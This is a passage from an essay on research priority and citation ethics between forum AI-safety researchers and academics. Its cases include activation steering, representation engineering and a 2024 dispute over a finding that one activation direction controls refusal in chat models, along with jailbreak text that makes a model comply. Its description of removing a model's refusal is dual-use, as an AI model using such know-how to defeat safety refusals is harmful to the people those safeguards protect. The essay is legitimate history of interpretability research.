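Conferences also use the idea of publication to stop authors from submitting the same paper twice. Under the ICLR guidelines for 2027, authors may submit work that has already appeared on "non-peer reviewed websites (like arXiv)". This presumably includes LessWrong, so a forum author can still publish the work as a paper later. The same guidelines call every submitted paper archival "for scientific purposes", and ICLR will not delete one after the deadline even if its authors withdraw it. Yet ICLR calls rejected papers "non-archival", which means that their authors may submit them elsewhere. A rejected ICLR paper is therefore public, dated and stable, and can establish priority, although the next conference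 will not count it as published. Likewise, a forum post may have priority even if a reviewer is right that it "isn't published" in this sense.

### Perelman's proofs

Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture is the best-known test of whether priority requires journal publication. The Russian mathematician posted a preprint on arXiv in November 2002 and two more in March and July 2003. Together they proved the conjecture, which dated from 1904, and the broader geometrization conjecture. He never submitted them to a journal. The International Mathematical Union awarded him the Fields Medal in 2006, and the Clay Mathematics Institute awarded him its million-dollar prize in 2010, but he declined both. The institute made its award even though its rules normally required publication in a refereed journal.

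Perelman's preprints were public, dated and stable, but their completeness was harder to judge because he wrote tersely. In the abstract of the first, he promised only "a sketch of an eclectic proof" of the geometrization conjecture. Three pairs of mathematicians spent years writing out the details. One pair, Bruce Kleiner and John Lott, found some incorrect statements and incomplete arguments, but they could repair all of them with Perelman's own methods. A good working standard for "complete enough to use" is that others can fill in the details without a new idea or the author's help.

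Another pair, Huai-Dong Cao and Xi-Ping Zhu, published an account of more than 300 pages in a refereed journal in 2006. Its title described it as "a complete proof" and an application of the theory of Perelman and Richard Hamilton, the American mathematician whose programme Perelman had completed. If only refereed publication counted, Cao and Zhu would have a strong claim to be the first to publish a proof. Mathematicians continued to credit Perelman, and Cao and Zhu later released a revised version whose title attributed the proof to Hamilton and Perelman.

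Perelman's case is strong evidence against treating peer review as a condition of priority. It is not evidence against the arXiv-date rule, which his main preprints meet as full-length papers on arXiv. It also doesn't directly show that a forum would have done as well. But if he had put the same files on a personal website and an independent archive had saved dated copies, the mathematics would have been just as usable, and it is hard to see why his priority should have been weaker.

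Grigori Perelman might have received credit more slowly without his unusual advantages in getting people to read his work. He was already known for solving another long-standing problem in geometry, he wrote to several specialists about his first preprint, and the Poincaré conjecture was famous enough that experts dropped other work to check his proof. A LessWrong author with a new idea about language models can rarely count on any of this. People who test the idea usually need to run their own experiments, and they write up the results in a separate paper with its own title and references.

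## When two methods are the same idea: activation steering and representation engineering

Two arguments in 2023 over steering language models centered on whether a later method was the same idea as an earlier one or merely similar. In May, Dan Hendrycks complained that a LessWrong post had neglected an academic paper. In October, he, Andy Zou and others released a paper that an academic accused of neglecting five years of earlier work.

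### Three methods

The academics whom Hendrycks had in mind in May had found a way to edit a model's weights. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, fine-tune a trained model, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples. They then subtract the old weights from the new ones and call the difference a task vector, τ:

τ = θ(fine-tuned) − θ(original)

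"Editing Models with Task Arithmetic" edits a model by computing θ(new) = θ(original) + λτ, where τ is the task vector (the fine-tuned weights minus the original weights) and λ sets the strength of the edit. Setting λ = 1 gives the fine-tuned model, and a negative λ moves the model away from the task. To make OpenAI's language model GPT-2 Large less toxic, the paper first fine-tuned a copy on toxic comments, which raised the share of toxic outputs from 4.8 to 57 percent. Subtracting the resulting task vector from the original model lowered the share to 0.8 percent and made the model only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. Fine-tuning on polite comments instead lowered the share to 1.8 percent.

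Alexander Turner and his co-authors posted activation addition on LessWrong in May 2023 and released a preprint in August. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, leave the weights alone. They run the model on two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", record the activations at one layer, and subtract. Then they run the model on the user's prompt, add a multiple of the difference at the same layer, and let the model carry on:

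h(new) = h + c × (h(Love) − h(Hate))

In the post, they used GPT-2-XL with c = 5 and the prompt "I hate you because". The ordinary model continued with an insult, while one steered continuation was "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". They said they had picked the best of three outputs to show. They also reported that adding "Love" without subtracting "Hate" worked badly, and that they had searched for an hour without finding a vector that made the model speak French. In the later paper, a vector for weddings made the model mention weddings more than 90 percent of the time at the best layer, compared with about 2 percent without steering.

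Representation engineering uses many contrasting examples, whereas activation addition uses one pair. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) give the model each text in a set twice, for instance once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to be dishonest. They record the activations both times and subtract within each pair. Then they reverse the sign of every other difference and apply principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. They call this direction the "reading vector" v. Between 5 and 128 examples are usually enough.

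Researchers can read the concept by computing v · h. With a vector for honesty, this distinguished held-out honest runs from dishonest ones with over 90 percent accuracy. Researchers can also add v to the activations or subtract it to push the model towards or away from the concept, exactly as in activation addition.

### A two-number example

A toy layer takes in two numbers and outputs two numbers, the second of which measures friendliness. Its weights are a grid with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), so it outputs its input unchanged. Text A arrives as (2, 1) and text B as (0, 1).

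Suppose fine-tuning on friendly text changes the second row to (0.5, 1). The task vector then has a single non-zero entry, 0.5. Adding it raises A's friendliness to 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2, but B's stays at 0.5 × 0 + 1 = 1.

For activation addition, suppose the layer outputs (2, 3) for "Love" and (1, 1) for "Hate". The difference is (1, 2). With c = 0.5, the method adds (0.5, 1) to the layer's output for both texts.

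For representation engineering, suppose four pairs of prompts give the differences (1, 2), (−1, 2), (−1, 2) and (1, 2). Reversing the sign of every other difference gives (−1, −2), (−1, 2), (1, −2) and (1, 2). These points spread twice as far in the second coordinate as in the first, so the reading vector is (0, 1).

| Method | Text A, originally (2, 1) | Text B, originally (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
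| Task arithmetic, λ = 1 | (2, 2) | (0, 1) |
| Activation addition, c = 0.5 | (2.5, 2) | (0.5, 2) |
| Reading vector, added once | (2, 2) | (0, 2) |

The difference from the single pair included a change in the first number that was unrelated to friendliness. This noise cancelled out over the four pairs. The plain average of the four differences, (0, 2), points in the same direction as the reading vector, so in this example the extra pairs helped but the more complex mathematics did not.

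Text B separates the weight method from the other two. If W is a layer's weight matrix, x its input, τ a task vector and λ its scale, then (W + λτ)x = Wx + λτx. Adding a task vector to one layer's weights therefore has the same effect as adding an activation vector that depends on the text, whereas a steering vector is the same for every text. Turner and colleagues say that a steering vector acts like a "virtual bias term", a bias being a constant that a layer adds to its output. The equivalence is exact only for one linear layer. Real networks have many layers with non-linear steps between them, and task arithmetic changes all the layers.

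### Older steps

None of these researchers invented the practice of adding a direction to a network's numbers. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace both task vectors and steering vectors to the vector arithmetic popularized by word2vec, a 2013 method for representing words as lists of numbers. In word2vec, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives something close to "queen".

Turner and colleagues cite the same work and 2016 research on image generators, in which adding a "smile" direction made generated faces smile. Among language model methods, they call the 2020 Plug and Play Language Model an early antecedent. It uses a separate classifier to adjust the activations while the model writes.

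The closest predecessor came in 2022, when Subramani and others searched for the vector that would make a frozen model produce a chosen sentence. They used gradient descent, which changes the vector a little at a time to reduce the error. The method worked almost perfectly, but every new vector needed its own search.

In 2023, Li and others published inference-time intervention, a method very similar to activation addition. Li's group trained simple classifiers to find the parts of the model whose activations differ between true and false statements, and added a steering vector there at every token. Their method needed dozens of examples, while activation addition can work with two prompts. Turner's group describes Li's work as independent and mentioned it in a follow-up post as a complement to their own.

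### The dispute of May 2023

As first published, the LessWrong post compared its method with task arithmetic in one sentence of a footnote. Hendrycks initially misread the related-work section, but he then asked a better question, whether adding activation vectors differs much from adding weight vectors. He also had a point about the forum's readers. An admirer had called the post the most impressive concrete achievement in alignment they had seen. Hendrycks asked what it implied about the forum's ability to notice progress published elsewhere if academics with no particular interest in existential risk had published a similar idea months earlier.

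A commenter answered that the two methods were really different because of how much computation they need. A task vector requires fine-tuning, with many backward passes (the step of training that works out how to change each weight) over a lot of data. A steering vector requires a forward pass on a few words, which the commenter thought took orders of magnitude less computation. Hendrycks agreed that steering vectors were more efficient and asked for a measurement of whether they performed worse. The commenter thought this was sensible and suggested comparing how well the two methods reduced toxicity.

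After the argument over arXiv dates, the critic who sided with Hendrycks wrote that they could not tell whether the post was basically the same as the task arithmetic paper, and assumed it was. One of the post's authors replied that the two were very different and offered clearer wording. The task arithmetic paper fine-tuned a model and did arithmetic on its weights, while the post left the weights unchanged and changed the activations as the model ran.

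The critic's next comment strengthened the objection. They now thought that Hendrycks had focused too much on one paper, and that the post did cite most of the related work. But they saw all of that work as variations on one idea, in which a researcher finds a direction by training or averaging and applies it to the weights or activations of an image or language model. They thought the team behind the post had "adapted some well-explored ideas" to a use they cared about, and that a phrase like "a new way of interacting with LLMs" would mislead readers.

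The first of two technical claims supporting this view is that averaging is roughly the same as a single step of gradient descent. This is exactly true for a linear classifier trained to separate "love" activations from "hate" activations, with equal numbers of each, logistic loss and all weights starting at zero. The first training step moves the weights along the difference between the two averages, which is the direction that averaging gives. But the claim does not cover Subramani's method, where the search aims at a particular output sentence and has to run through the rest of the model.

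The other claim is that an idea that works on weights usually works on activations too. Nobody in the thread tested it.

The authors added a paragraph that calls task arithmetic a "dual" version of their method that requires fine-tuning. Near the top of the current post, they write that they were not the first to steer a language model by adding activation vectors, but were the first to do it without machine optimization to find the vectors. This claim is narrower than the one the critic quoted and fits the history much better. The summary still advertises "a new scalable way" of interacting with language models.

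### The later versions of the paper

The August preprint was titled *Activation Addition: Steering Language Models Without Optimization*, so the narrower claim was now in the title. In a later version, Turner and colleagues report tests on LLaMA-3, which Meta released in 2024. They dropped "without optimization" from the title and changed what they present as new. In the abstract, they credit Subramani's group with the steering vector. They say they "unify past literature on related topics" under the name activation engineering, and they claim the best results so far at reducing toxicity and turning negative text positive.

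They also include a table that sorts steering methods by where the vector acts and how researchers obtain it. Task arithmetic acts on weights, using vectors from fine-tuning, while Subramani's method acts on activations, using vectors found by search. Activation addition is in the same cell as inference-time intervention. Including this table in the original post would have given Hendrycks the conceptual comparison he wanted.

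Turner's group explain that they did not compare activation addition with fine-tuning because they were interested in lighter methods. The published toxicity figures can't replace that experiment because Turner's and Ilharco's groups used different models and scoring software, although the figures appear to clearly favor task arithmetic. On Meta's OPT model, activation addition lowered the average toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112 and made the text noticeably less fluent. Ilharco's group used task arithmetic to lower theirs from 0.06 to 0.01 with little damage.

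### How the representation engineering paper treats activation addition

Hendrycks is the last-named author of *Representation Engineering*, so the paper is a good test of his own standard. It does well on activation addition. Zou and colleagues cite the preprint and the four blog posts that led up to it, along with three posts by Nina Rimsky on similar techniques. They correctly describe activation addition as using the difference between activations on individual examples. In their introduction, they explain that they also aim to read concepts as well as control them, and that they add methods that retrain part of the model. They present their methods as improvements on this line of work.

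Representation Engineering also compares its methods with activation addition on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to tempt a model into repeating common misconceptions. In the version used, the model has to pick the one true answer from several. The paper steers two LLaMA-2 chat models towards honesty, using the instructions "Give a truthful answer" and "Give an untruthful answer" to find the directions. For activation addition, it uses a variant that it reports outperformed the original.

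| Method | 7B model, percent correct | 13B model, percent correct |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 31.0 | 35.9 |
| Activation addition (variant) | 33.7 | 38.8 |
| Reading vector | 34.1 | 42.4 |
| Contrast vector | 47.9 | 54.0 |
| LoRRA | 42.3 | 47.5 |

The reading vector did only a little better than activation addition. The contrast vector did far better, although its method is closer to activation addition than the reading vector's is. Zou's group run the user's question through the model under both instructions, subtract the activations, and add the difference, working upwards from the earliest layer they edit. This produces a new vector for every question and takes over three times as much computing per answer.

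LoRRA (low-rank representation adaptation) removes that overhead. Zou's group trained small extra weight matrices until the model produced the steered activations without being steered. LoRRA kept more than half of the contrast vector's gain. This is the best evidence in these papers for the critic's claim that what works on activations usually works on weights.

A LessWrong reader asked why the paper compared its steering methods only with activation addition, and whether there were others "outside the LW sphere". Someone else relayed Zou's answer that inference-time intervention trains on TruthfulQA questions, so a comparison would be unfair. This is a reasonable answer for that one method. The reader's wider suspicion, that the researchers had looked mainly at work from their own community, resembles what Hendrycks had said about LessWrong in May.

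### Belinkov's objection

Yonatan Belinkov, a professor at the Technion in Israel and a founder of the BlackBoxNLP workshop, welcomed the paper on social media as important work, but added that it "fails to engage with a large body of work on these topics" from the previous five years. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who reprint his message, say the missing work included direct precedents and improved baselines.

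Belinkov was right to object to how Zou and colleagues treat earlier NLP research. They cite Belinkov's review of probing, the practice of training a small classifier to predict some property of a text from a model's activations, and a 2021 paper on removing the directions that probes find. But they give this field very little space, and they say that earlier work on locating concepts "focused primarily on vision models". According to Saphra and Wiegreffe's history, NLP researchers had been probing language models for linguistic information since about 2016. By 2019 they had linked individual neurons to sentiment, syntax and bias, and many had checked their findings by changing the neurons.

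The missing baselines matter more for the science. Some early probes seemed to extract more information from random numbers than from trained models, so researchers learned to build controls. Zou's group address a related problem by testing whether each direction predicts the concept, whether adding it changes the model's behaviour, and whether removing it hurts performance. Still, a reader who knew only their paper might think these precautions were new.

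There is no sign that Zou's group took anything from the NLP literature without saying so. Hendrycks had told the post's writers that a paper should explicitly contrast fairly similar approaches and preferably test them against each other. His own paper met that standard for activation addition but not for much of the NLP work.

### How later writers share the credit

Writers on steering now give several accounts of its origin. In *Steering off Course*, a peer-reviewed conference paper, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) cite Subramani, Turner and Rimsky together for the claim that steering needs little data. They also name Turner and Zou alongside two other groups when listing ways to make steering vectors. They do not say who came first, and they don't need to in a paper about reliability.

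"Task vector" is the name of two unrelated methods, one from Ilharco's group and the other from a 2023 paper by Hendel and others. In the Hendel paper, a task vector is the list of activations that a model computes after reading a few worked examples of a task. The researcher then substitutes these activations for the ones the model computes on a new question. A search for the term will find both methods.

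*An Introduction to Representation Engineering*, a guide on LessWrong, credits Turner and colleagues as the first to extract vectors for concepts and steer a language model with them, and describes the work of Zou and colleagues as an important follow-up. This ranking depends on what the guide includes. It covers only language models, so it leaves out image generators, and it excludes earlier steering vectors because they targeted an exact sentence or a single fact rather than a general behaviour.

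But the guide, like at least two academic surveys, uses "representation engineering" for the whole family of methods. Anyone who learns the field from these texts will see activation addition presented as one kind of representation engineering, although activation addition came five months earlier. Turner's group point out in their paper that Zou's work followed theirs.

### A test of sameness

Two methods may differ in many ways, and each side will naturally stress the differences that suit it. A fair test is to check whether each difference changes the resources the method needs or what the model does. If it changes neither, it is only a difference in description.

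| Difference | Effect on cost | Effect on results |
|---|---|---|
| Weights or activations | Fine-tuning against two short forward passes | The change depends on the text or is the same for every text; no direct comparison |
| Searching for a vector or subtracting to get it | A search for each vector against one subtraction | An exact sentence against a general topic or tone |
| One pair of prompts or many | A few dozen more examples | 0.4 and 3.6 points better on TruthfulQA |
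| One vector for all questions or a new one for each | Over three times the computing per answer | 13.8 and 11.6 points better on TruthfulQA |
| Studying the model "top-down" or "bottom-up" | None | None |

By this test, task arithmetic and activation addition are different methods. Both subtract and add, but that technique is older than either, and only activation addition can be done in ten minutes on a laptop. The academics' December date therefore gives them no priority over the LessWrong post. They did deserve the comparison that Hendrycks asked for, and the one in the post was improved after his request.

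The critic was also right that Turner's group had adapted an old idea. But the group added a way to get the vector with almost no effort, and evidence that this crude procedure works on a language model. Most of the novelty is in the reduced effort, which the critic's scheme doesn't take into account.

Steering with a reading vector is much closer to activation addition. The LessWrong post *On Scott Alexander's description of Representation Engineering* treats taking the difference between two groups' average activations as equivalent to activation addition, and with one example in each group the calculation is the same. Zou and colleagues compared several ways of finding a direction for how pleasant a situation is, and this difference of averages performed best overall. It is fair to call a reading vector, when used for steering, a refinement of Turner's idea with more data. Contrast vectors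 and LoRRA are new contributions, since both changed the results a great deal. The size of those changes is uncertain because they were measured on one benchmark and two models of the same family. When Da Silva and colleagues tried three other steering methods on up to 36 models, many models showed no improvement.

The older academic work's claim to priority is strongest for reading representations. The LessWrong critic wrote that Zou's group had not shown that their method adds much to linear probes, which are extremely well known. Zou answered a similar objection by saying that his method often needs no labels, and that ordinary probes often generalise badly and are ineffective for control. The results on control support him. The lack of labels is less of an advantage than it sounds, because somebody still has to build examples that differ mainly in the concept of interest, which takes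 much the same work as labelling.

Zou's group borrowed the contrast between "top-down" and "bottom-up" research from neuroscience, and it changed only how the techniques were described. The same LessWrong author still thought the framing was useful, and perhaps an improvement on existing work. A good description can earn credit for making scattered techniques look like one subject, but it doesn't establish priority over the people who invented them.

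## What failing to cite amounts to: the refusal direction and the charge of reinvention

A gap in a reference list looks the same whatever caused it. When Belinkov complained about the representation engineering paper, he could see that Zou and Hendrycks had said little about earlier NLP research. He could not tell from the paper whether they had forgotten that research, had never read it, or had preferred not to mention it. People judge these failings very differently:

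- Oversight: the authors knew the earlier work and would have cited it if they had stopped to think.
- Ignorance of a literature: the authors did not know the work existed, often because it came from a community whose papers they don't read.
- Misconduct: the authors took something from the earlier work and let readers believe it was their own.

In the invented case, Hale didn't cite Brandt because he didn't know of Brandt's work. Moreau's failure to cite Hale was an oversight at best, and would have been misconduct if she had taken the method from him.

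### What the codes forbid

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which publishes many computer science proceedings, sets out a scale of penalties for plagiarism in *Penalties for Publication Violations* (2023). It defines plagiarism as taking another's work and including it in a new one as one's own "without proper attribution and citation of the original source". The work taken can be text, images, "research artifacts or other intellectual property", so plagiarism can occur without copied sentences. Penalties depend mostly on what the authors intended or should have known.

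| Level | What the committee finds | Consequence for a published paper | Ban from ACM venues |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | A correctable mistake, or demonstrably no intentional misconduct | Correction notice and official warning | None |
| II | Possibly only carelessness, but harm that requires retraction | Retraction | None |
| III | Conduct that a reasonable person would have known was inappropriate | Retraction | One year |
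| IV | Intentional or repeated misconduct | Retraction | Two years |
| V | Egregious misconduct, or repeated violations at level IV | Retraction, and ACM notifies employers | Five years |

Authors can therefore break ACM's rules without meaning to. But the definition requires taking from the earlier work, so people who never saw that work have not plagiarised it, even if theirs closely resembles it.

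Many journal editors follow guidance from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), of which ACM is a member. COPE's *Plagiarism in a submitted manuscript* (2021) is a flowchart that starts when a reviewer reports suspected plagiarism. The editor then collects documentary evidence and checks the degree of copying. COPE leaves the definition of plagiarism to each journal. For articles already in print, *Plagiarism in a published article* (2021) has the editor write to the authors and consider a correction or retraction. This procedure works well for copied paragraphs, which an editor can compare side by side, but it helps much less when the complaint is that two groups expressed the same idea in different words.

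Springer's guidance for editors, *Duplication of text and/or figures (plagiarism)*, mentions theories as something an author can plagiarise. It tells editors to ask whether a case is an honest mistake or an intentional deviation from scientific norms, and warns of many grey areas in between.

The US government draws the line more sharply. *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), a rule from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), has applied in full since January 2026 to research that the Public Health Service funds. Very little work on language models falls under it, but its wording is useful. *Plagiarism* (2024), in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines plagiarism as "the appropriation of another person's ideas, processes, results, or words, without giving appropriate credit" and excludes "authorship or credit disputes". The companion definition,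 *Research misconduct* (2024), excludes honest error. HHS proposed a definition of "honest error" but dropped it after commenters said it didn't make the rule clearer, so institutions must decide for themselves what counts.

None of these codes covers a LessWrong post. ACM's, for example, applies to articles that authors submit to ACM or publish with it.

### Olah's principles

Chris Olah, who helped start the Circuits thread, wrote down his rules for crediting others in *Collaboration & Credit Principles* (May 2019). He says citations help readers find related work and also allocate credit. He thinks allocating credit deserves particular care because it can affect people's careers and, in some cases, their immigration status.

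Olah asks authors to cite all work they "significantly build on", including software and data, even if it has no "paper version". He lists blog posts, code, private correspondence and unpublished work. He says citation matters more when the earlier work has few citations or its author is junior, and he asks authors to be open to correction when they have missed something. Elsewhere in the essay, he advises them to acknowledge anyone they remember having significant conversations with about the research.

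These rules require more than the codes do, but Olah proposes no penalties. That fits his view that most problems of attribution are mistakes rather than malice, which he supports with his experience but no figures. He also writes that credit "isn't zero sum". This is true of thanking someone, since the author loses nothing by it, but less true of priority, because under the rule that Strevens analysed a community rewards only one discoverer. Still, later authors rarely lose their own reward by citing an earlier work, and Olah is surely right that leaving out someone who deserved credit usually does more harm than including someone who didn't.

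### The refusal dispute of April 2024

Companies train chat models to refuse harmful requests. On 27 April 2024, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) published *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, a post previewing a paper. They reported that a single direction in a chat model's activations largely governs whether it refuses, and that this holds for open models from several developers. They did the work under the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda in the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program (MATS), which trains people entering alignment research.

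Hendrycks's account replied with a message from Zou. Their representation engineering paper had come out more than six months earlier, and Zou wrote that its section 6.2 "shows exactly this". He also pointed to the demonstration in the paper's code repository.

The team behind the post replied that they had read section 6.2 carefully before writing and that it reported something else. In its first experiment, Zou's group found a direction for harmfulness in Vicuna-13B. Readings along this direction distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones with 90 percent accuracy. The readings stayed accurate when the group added text designed to trick the model into complying, even though the model then stopped refusing. Zou's group concluded that the model still recognised the harm and that "other factors" must explain why it complied. In the second experiment, they strengthened the harmfulness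 direction and the model refused more often.

The authors granted that making a model refuse more wasn't new. Their main result was that models consistently stopped refusing while still writing coherently, which section 6.2 did not discuss. The demonstration showed this, but only for one prompt on one model, and a similar approach had not worked reliably in the authors' informal tests.

Zou did not accept the distinction. He thought that making a model refuse more and making it refuse less were two sides of one result, and that either would show that a single direction can control refusal. Because the authors had read the earlier paper carefully, he argued, they had knowingly left out what were probably the most closely related experiments. He wrote that this was "generally considered plagiarism or citation misconduct", though he allowed that norms for a blog post are weaker. According to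 an addition to the comment, the project's supervisor had discussed the earlier paper with Hendrycks months before, and the lead author had discussed it with Zou.

After the first comment was edited to add "This should be cited", the authors called the request "highly reasonable" and said the omission was their fault, but they still disputed the claim that their work was the same.

They then revised the post, adding a related-work section with a note dated 28 April. In that section they say that section 6.2 "overlaps significantly" with their results on making models refuse more, but reports nothing on the opposite effect. Elsewhere, the current text of *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* describes the overlapping result as "unsurprising and implied by prior work". They also removed the section headed "Citing this work". One of them apologised for overlooking related work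 in the post, and said they had always planned a related-work section for the paper and would have cited Zou's group there.

The two sides then settled part of the dispute when Nanda agreed on X that the earlier paper was highly relevant and said he would cite it. The Dan H account replied that this resolved the matter, provided the coverage was fair. The account had also complained that votes had quickly taken one of the comments to −18, and had suspected people of ganging up to bury an embarrassing mistake.

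*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) appeared on arXiv on 17 June and later at NeurIPS. It extended the finding to 13 chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Its title repeats, almost word for word, the claim that Zou had called a duplicate. Nina Rimsky (listed as Panickssery) and Daniel Paleka, who had been thanked in the post for conversations and review, became co-authors of the paper.

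### Which charge holds

The charge of duplication is weak. Zou's group had written that recognising harm did not explain whether the model refused, which is very different from saying that one direction governs refusal. The contrast is slightly less clear than it looks, because the post makes no claim about what its direction represents and allows that it might be "harm" or "danger". Even so, the post tested many models where section 6.2 tested one, and measured an effect that the paper did not report. A commenter who knew all the post's authors said that changing an experimental setup and scaling it up is "valuable original work", but thought the post had at first assigned credit poorly, and linked to Olah's principles in support.

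The complaint about the missing citation was right. The authors said they had drawn inspiration from the representation engineering paper, which meets Olah's condition of building significantly on a work. They knew about the paper, although they could say they hadn't known about the demonstration.

The remaining question is whether the omission was an oversight or something worse. Hendrycks's side could argue that people who have just studied a paper closely are unlikely to forget it. But the post had no related-work section at all, so the representation engineering paper was not singled out. LessWrong readers already knew that paper, so leaving it out would hardly have hidden it. If an ACM committee had jurisdiction over forum posts, it would probably stop at level I, with a warning and a correction, and the post's authors had already corrected it within about two days.

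In a comment under the post, evidently by Nanda, the supervisor calls the refusal paper his most cited from the MATS program, with more than 400 citations. He adds that he often meets people who wrongly believe it introduced steering vectors, a credit neither side had asked for. A related-work section can do little to correct that belief among people who don't read it.

### Casper's charge of reinvention

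Zou and Hendrycks accused one group of neglecting one paper. In February 2023, Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, had argued on the Alignment Forum that the AI safety interpretability community as a whole kept reinventing, reframing or renaming what academics had already done.

Casper had co-written a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks. Only one of its 21 subsections was about circuits, the approach that dominated safety work, and the safety community had contributed a significant part of the research in only four. He had also often heard people in that community advise junior researchers to start projects rather than spend much time on the literature. He thought this advice was likely to leave them with blind spots.

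Most of his examples were of the following kind. The longest was about superposition and involved Olah's own articles.

| Work by safety researchers | What Casper compared it with | Objection or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Working out by hand what algorithm a network has learned | Program synthesis and induction, in which software writes a program to fit a specification or examples | A commenter found the link "possible but far from obvious" |
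| Finding the part of a network that does a task by discarding the rest | Network compression | Casper meant one way of generating hypotheses, not all work on circuits |
| Detecting deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims | Detecting trojans, which are behaviours that an attacker plants in a model and a cue sets off | A commenter replied that deception is a fuzzier category and may not change behaviour so visibly |
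| Contrast-consistent search, which trains a classifier on a model's activations to tell true statements from false ones | Probing, with self-supervised training on contrasting pairs | Casper called his own objections nitpicks |

The examples don't all support the same charge. Contrast-consistent search comes closest to a missing citation. Casper noted that the paper called its classifier a probe but did not discuss the literature on probing, where others had already trained probes without labels. His comparison with program synthesis was advice to people who study circuits to learn from a mature field in which researchers know that automatic methods struggle with large problems. A group that overlooks such a connection may waste years, but nobody loses priority. Casper also said that many safety researchers already understood the similarity to trojans.

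Several readers agreed with him. One saw the same pattern in forum research on teaching AI systems human values, and another saw it in the forum's treatment of causality. The second case led to an exchange about finite factored sets, a theory of causality developed on the forum. A reader thought a commenter meant that academic work already contained the theory, but couldn't find it in the paper the commenter had linked. The commenter explained that the theories were different but addressed the same question of how to study causes when nobody has specified the variables in advance. The commenter thought forum researchers might still add something new, but were unlikely to if they didn't know what hundreds of others had tried.

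Researchers working on a question that others have studied have good reason to read the earlier work, and usually to cite it, but sharing a question does not make their answer a reinvention.

### Complaints from the academic side

Many academics who study language models thought the neglect went beyond a few missed connections. Saphra and Wiegreffe collected their complaints from social media. Jacob Andreas of MIT was "excited" to see that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Tim Davidson found it exciting and concerning to watch mechanistic interpretability researchers rediscover known geometry in real time. Michael Saxon wrote of a group of people studying language models who "don't meaningfully engage" with the ACL literature, and others said that particular results were not new. These posts show that several people were irritated, but a handful of posts chosen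 to illustrate a dispute can't show how often the complaint was fair.

Saphra and Wiegreffe offer an explanation that doesn't assume bad faith. Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, when machine learning mostly meant image classification. Interpreting a network then usually meant making a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that mattered most to its answer. Olah wanted a name that would separate the study of circuits from such maps, and in computer vision his approach was new. In 2021 the researchers around him turned to language models, where NLP researchers had already been doing similar work for years. The newcomers kept the name and the impression that their programme was new.

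Their students then picked up the same impression. Popular tutorials and guides to mechanistic interpretability often start their coverage of the literature in 2021 or 2022, so a beginner could read everything they list and still not know about the earlier work. Saphra and Wiegreffe name MATS as a key point of entry for people from outside machine learning.

Most of these failures to cite come from ignorance of a literature, which none of the codes treats as misconduct. But ignorance is a weaker excuse when a community advises its members not to read, as Casper said his did. It stops being an excuse once somebody points out the missing work, and Olah's rule about being open to correction applies from then on.

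### Replies to the charge

The commenter who doubted the link with program synthesis thought it might be sensible to tell circuits researchers to read more about that field, but found it "far too strong" to call their work "reinventing", "reframing" or "renaming". This is a fair objection to some of Casper's examples, but not to contrast-consistent search, where the technique itself had close forerunners.

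Another reader voted strongly against Casper's post because they thought reframing and reinventing are valuable. Casper replied that he knew of no good argument for this and asked for one. Part of the answer is Merton's point that a rediscovery may do more for a field than the original did. A new vocabulary can also suggest new experiments. Neither point is a reason to leave out the old work, since readers can judge a reframing more easily when they can see what it reframes. Also, anyone who learns only the new name will not find the older papers in a search.

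On the academic side, Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the newcomers with making interpretability popular. Charities linked to effective altruism have given millions in grants, and Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, observed that people about to start a PhD were most excited about mechanistic interpretability. NLP researchers adopted the label in response. This popularity is a good reason for academics to welcome the newcomers, but it also makes careful citation more important, because when one community attracts most of the students, its reference lists determine which earlier researchers those students hear about.

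### Whether the divide has narrowed

By 2024 the two groups were attending some of the same events. BlackBoxNLP, the academics' workshop, had invited mechanistic interpretability researchers to join a panel on the divide in 2023, and their own meetings often included long-standing NLP researchers as speakers. Forum researchers still mostly stayed away from the specialised NLP venues, as Nanda conceded. The ACL's old ban on preprints was one thing that had discouraged them.

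The refusal work started as a forum post from a training program, and a major conference accepted the paper within the year. In 2026 a group at the Qatar Computing Research Institute tested the paper's central claim. Nadir Durrani, a member of the group, had been publishing on individual neurons in language models since 2019, well before most forum researchers took up the subject. The group engaged in detail with a neighbouring community's result, as Belinkov had asked Zou to do.

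Hawasly and Boughorbel (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared eleven kinds of refusal and non-compliance, including safety refusals, replies to requests the model can't fulfil, and needless refusals of harmless requests. They found that these correspond to distinct directions and called the single-direction account incomplete. But steering along any of the directions had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused, both when it should have and when it shouldn't have.

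The divide has narrowed in venues, vocabulary and the choice of problems, where it is easiest to observe. It is harder to say whether authors on either side now cite the other's older work more faithfully, because nobody seems to have compared their reference lists over time. One careful paper from Qatar or a few more angry posts would not be enough evidence to tell.

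## Independent rediscovery: activation patching, causal scrubbing and their academic forerunners

Two communities that seldom read each other's work can easily arrive at the same experiment. One standard experiment on language models is to run the model on one input, replace some of its activations with those it computed on a different input, and see how the output changes. Academics published two versions in 2020, called causal mediation analysis and interchange intervention. Many forum researchers learned it as activation patching, from a 2022 paper. In December 2022 Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, posted a more elaborate test called causal scrubbing on the Alignment Forum, which relies on the same kind of swap.

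A network that adds three numbers, a, b and c, is enough to compare the methods. One internal part, P, computes a + b, another, Q, copies c, and the output is P + Q.

| Input | P | Q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| (5, 3, 4) | 8 | 4 | 12 |

### Direct and indirect effects

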